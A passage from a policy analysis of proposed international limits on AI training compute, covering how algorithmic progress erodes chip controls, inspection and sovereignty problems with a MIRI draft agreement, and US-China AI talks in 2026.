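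Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that a developer can hide 1,000 H100s for a year. Those chips would perform about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of what the developer needs. If *a* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, better algorithms would close that gap in about 23 months if *a* is 3 and in nine months if it is 16. If the capability takes 10^28 FLOP, closing the gap would take about six years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

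Barnett is therefore probably right that compute controls will weaken if progress continues, but this could happen next year, or not until well into the 2030s if progress slows. His advice to act before any clear signal would apply equally in any year, so a government can't use it to decide when a costly measure has become worthwhile.

Some changes could also make this opportunity last longer. AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years, so if governments tracked all new production, the untracked chips would gradually become less useful. Dangerous uses of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors could find. A capability may also become less dangerous once society has built defences against it, as Heim and Koessler argued in discussing thresholds.

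These points weaken the case for an immediate halt more than the case for Barnett's recommendations. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, talk to rivals, and require developers to report on capabilities. Most of these measures would also help with export controls or domestic safety laws, so a government could adopt them without sharing his fears. His proposal to discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers is more contentious because it would make those buyers dependent on a few large cloud companies.

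### Sovereignty, trust and concentrated power

Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into valuable data centres, some of them used for military work. Supporters point to the START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites.

START is an encouraging precedent but only partly comparable. Its inspectors counted missiles, which have one purpose and are hard to mistake for anything else. AI inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from prohibited work on the same chips, and could learn commercial or military secrets in the process. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these problems out of their analysis but acknowledge that such problems may prevent verification before any technical limit does.

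Countries other than the United States and China have a different complaint, which is that the draft would have them accept limits that two foreign governments could change or block, or lose access to AI chips if they stayed out. Scher and colleagues reply that fewer decision-makers can act faster and that the council could admit more members. Ranking countries in this way damaged the AI Diffusion Rule, which only limited how many chips friendly countries could buy. India or France would have stronger grounds to object to an agreement that also limited what their researchers could study.

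Even if both main powers signed, each might fear that the other would leave the agreement and use its existing chips to race ahead. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time, perhaps to a decade, but would also end their permitted uses. The draft keeps the chips and relies on early detection and the threat of a response, which would begin with sanctions and could extend to disrupting another country's AI development. That threat would be either hard to believe or very dangerous between nuclear-armed states.

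Critics can also object that the agreement would give governments centralised computing, records of researchers' work and possibly the means to disable chips remotely, all of which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company might leave perhaps one to ten people in control. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries as safeguards.

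This reply is strong only if superintelligence is close and a few people could control it, but the new powers would exist from the day the agreement took effect. A government that is unsure about superintelligence could start with the less intrusive parts, such as declaring large data centres. The draft also proposes a staged version that begins with transparency.

### What governments and developers have done

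In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. A letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. Neither created a legal limit on training.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

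On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these commitments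 limits training compute or gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

Even the incident channel requires further action within each country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. California already requires such reports, but Congress does not yet.

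Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
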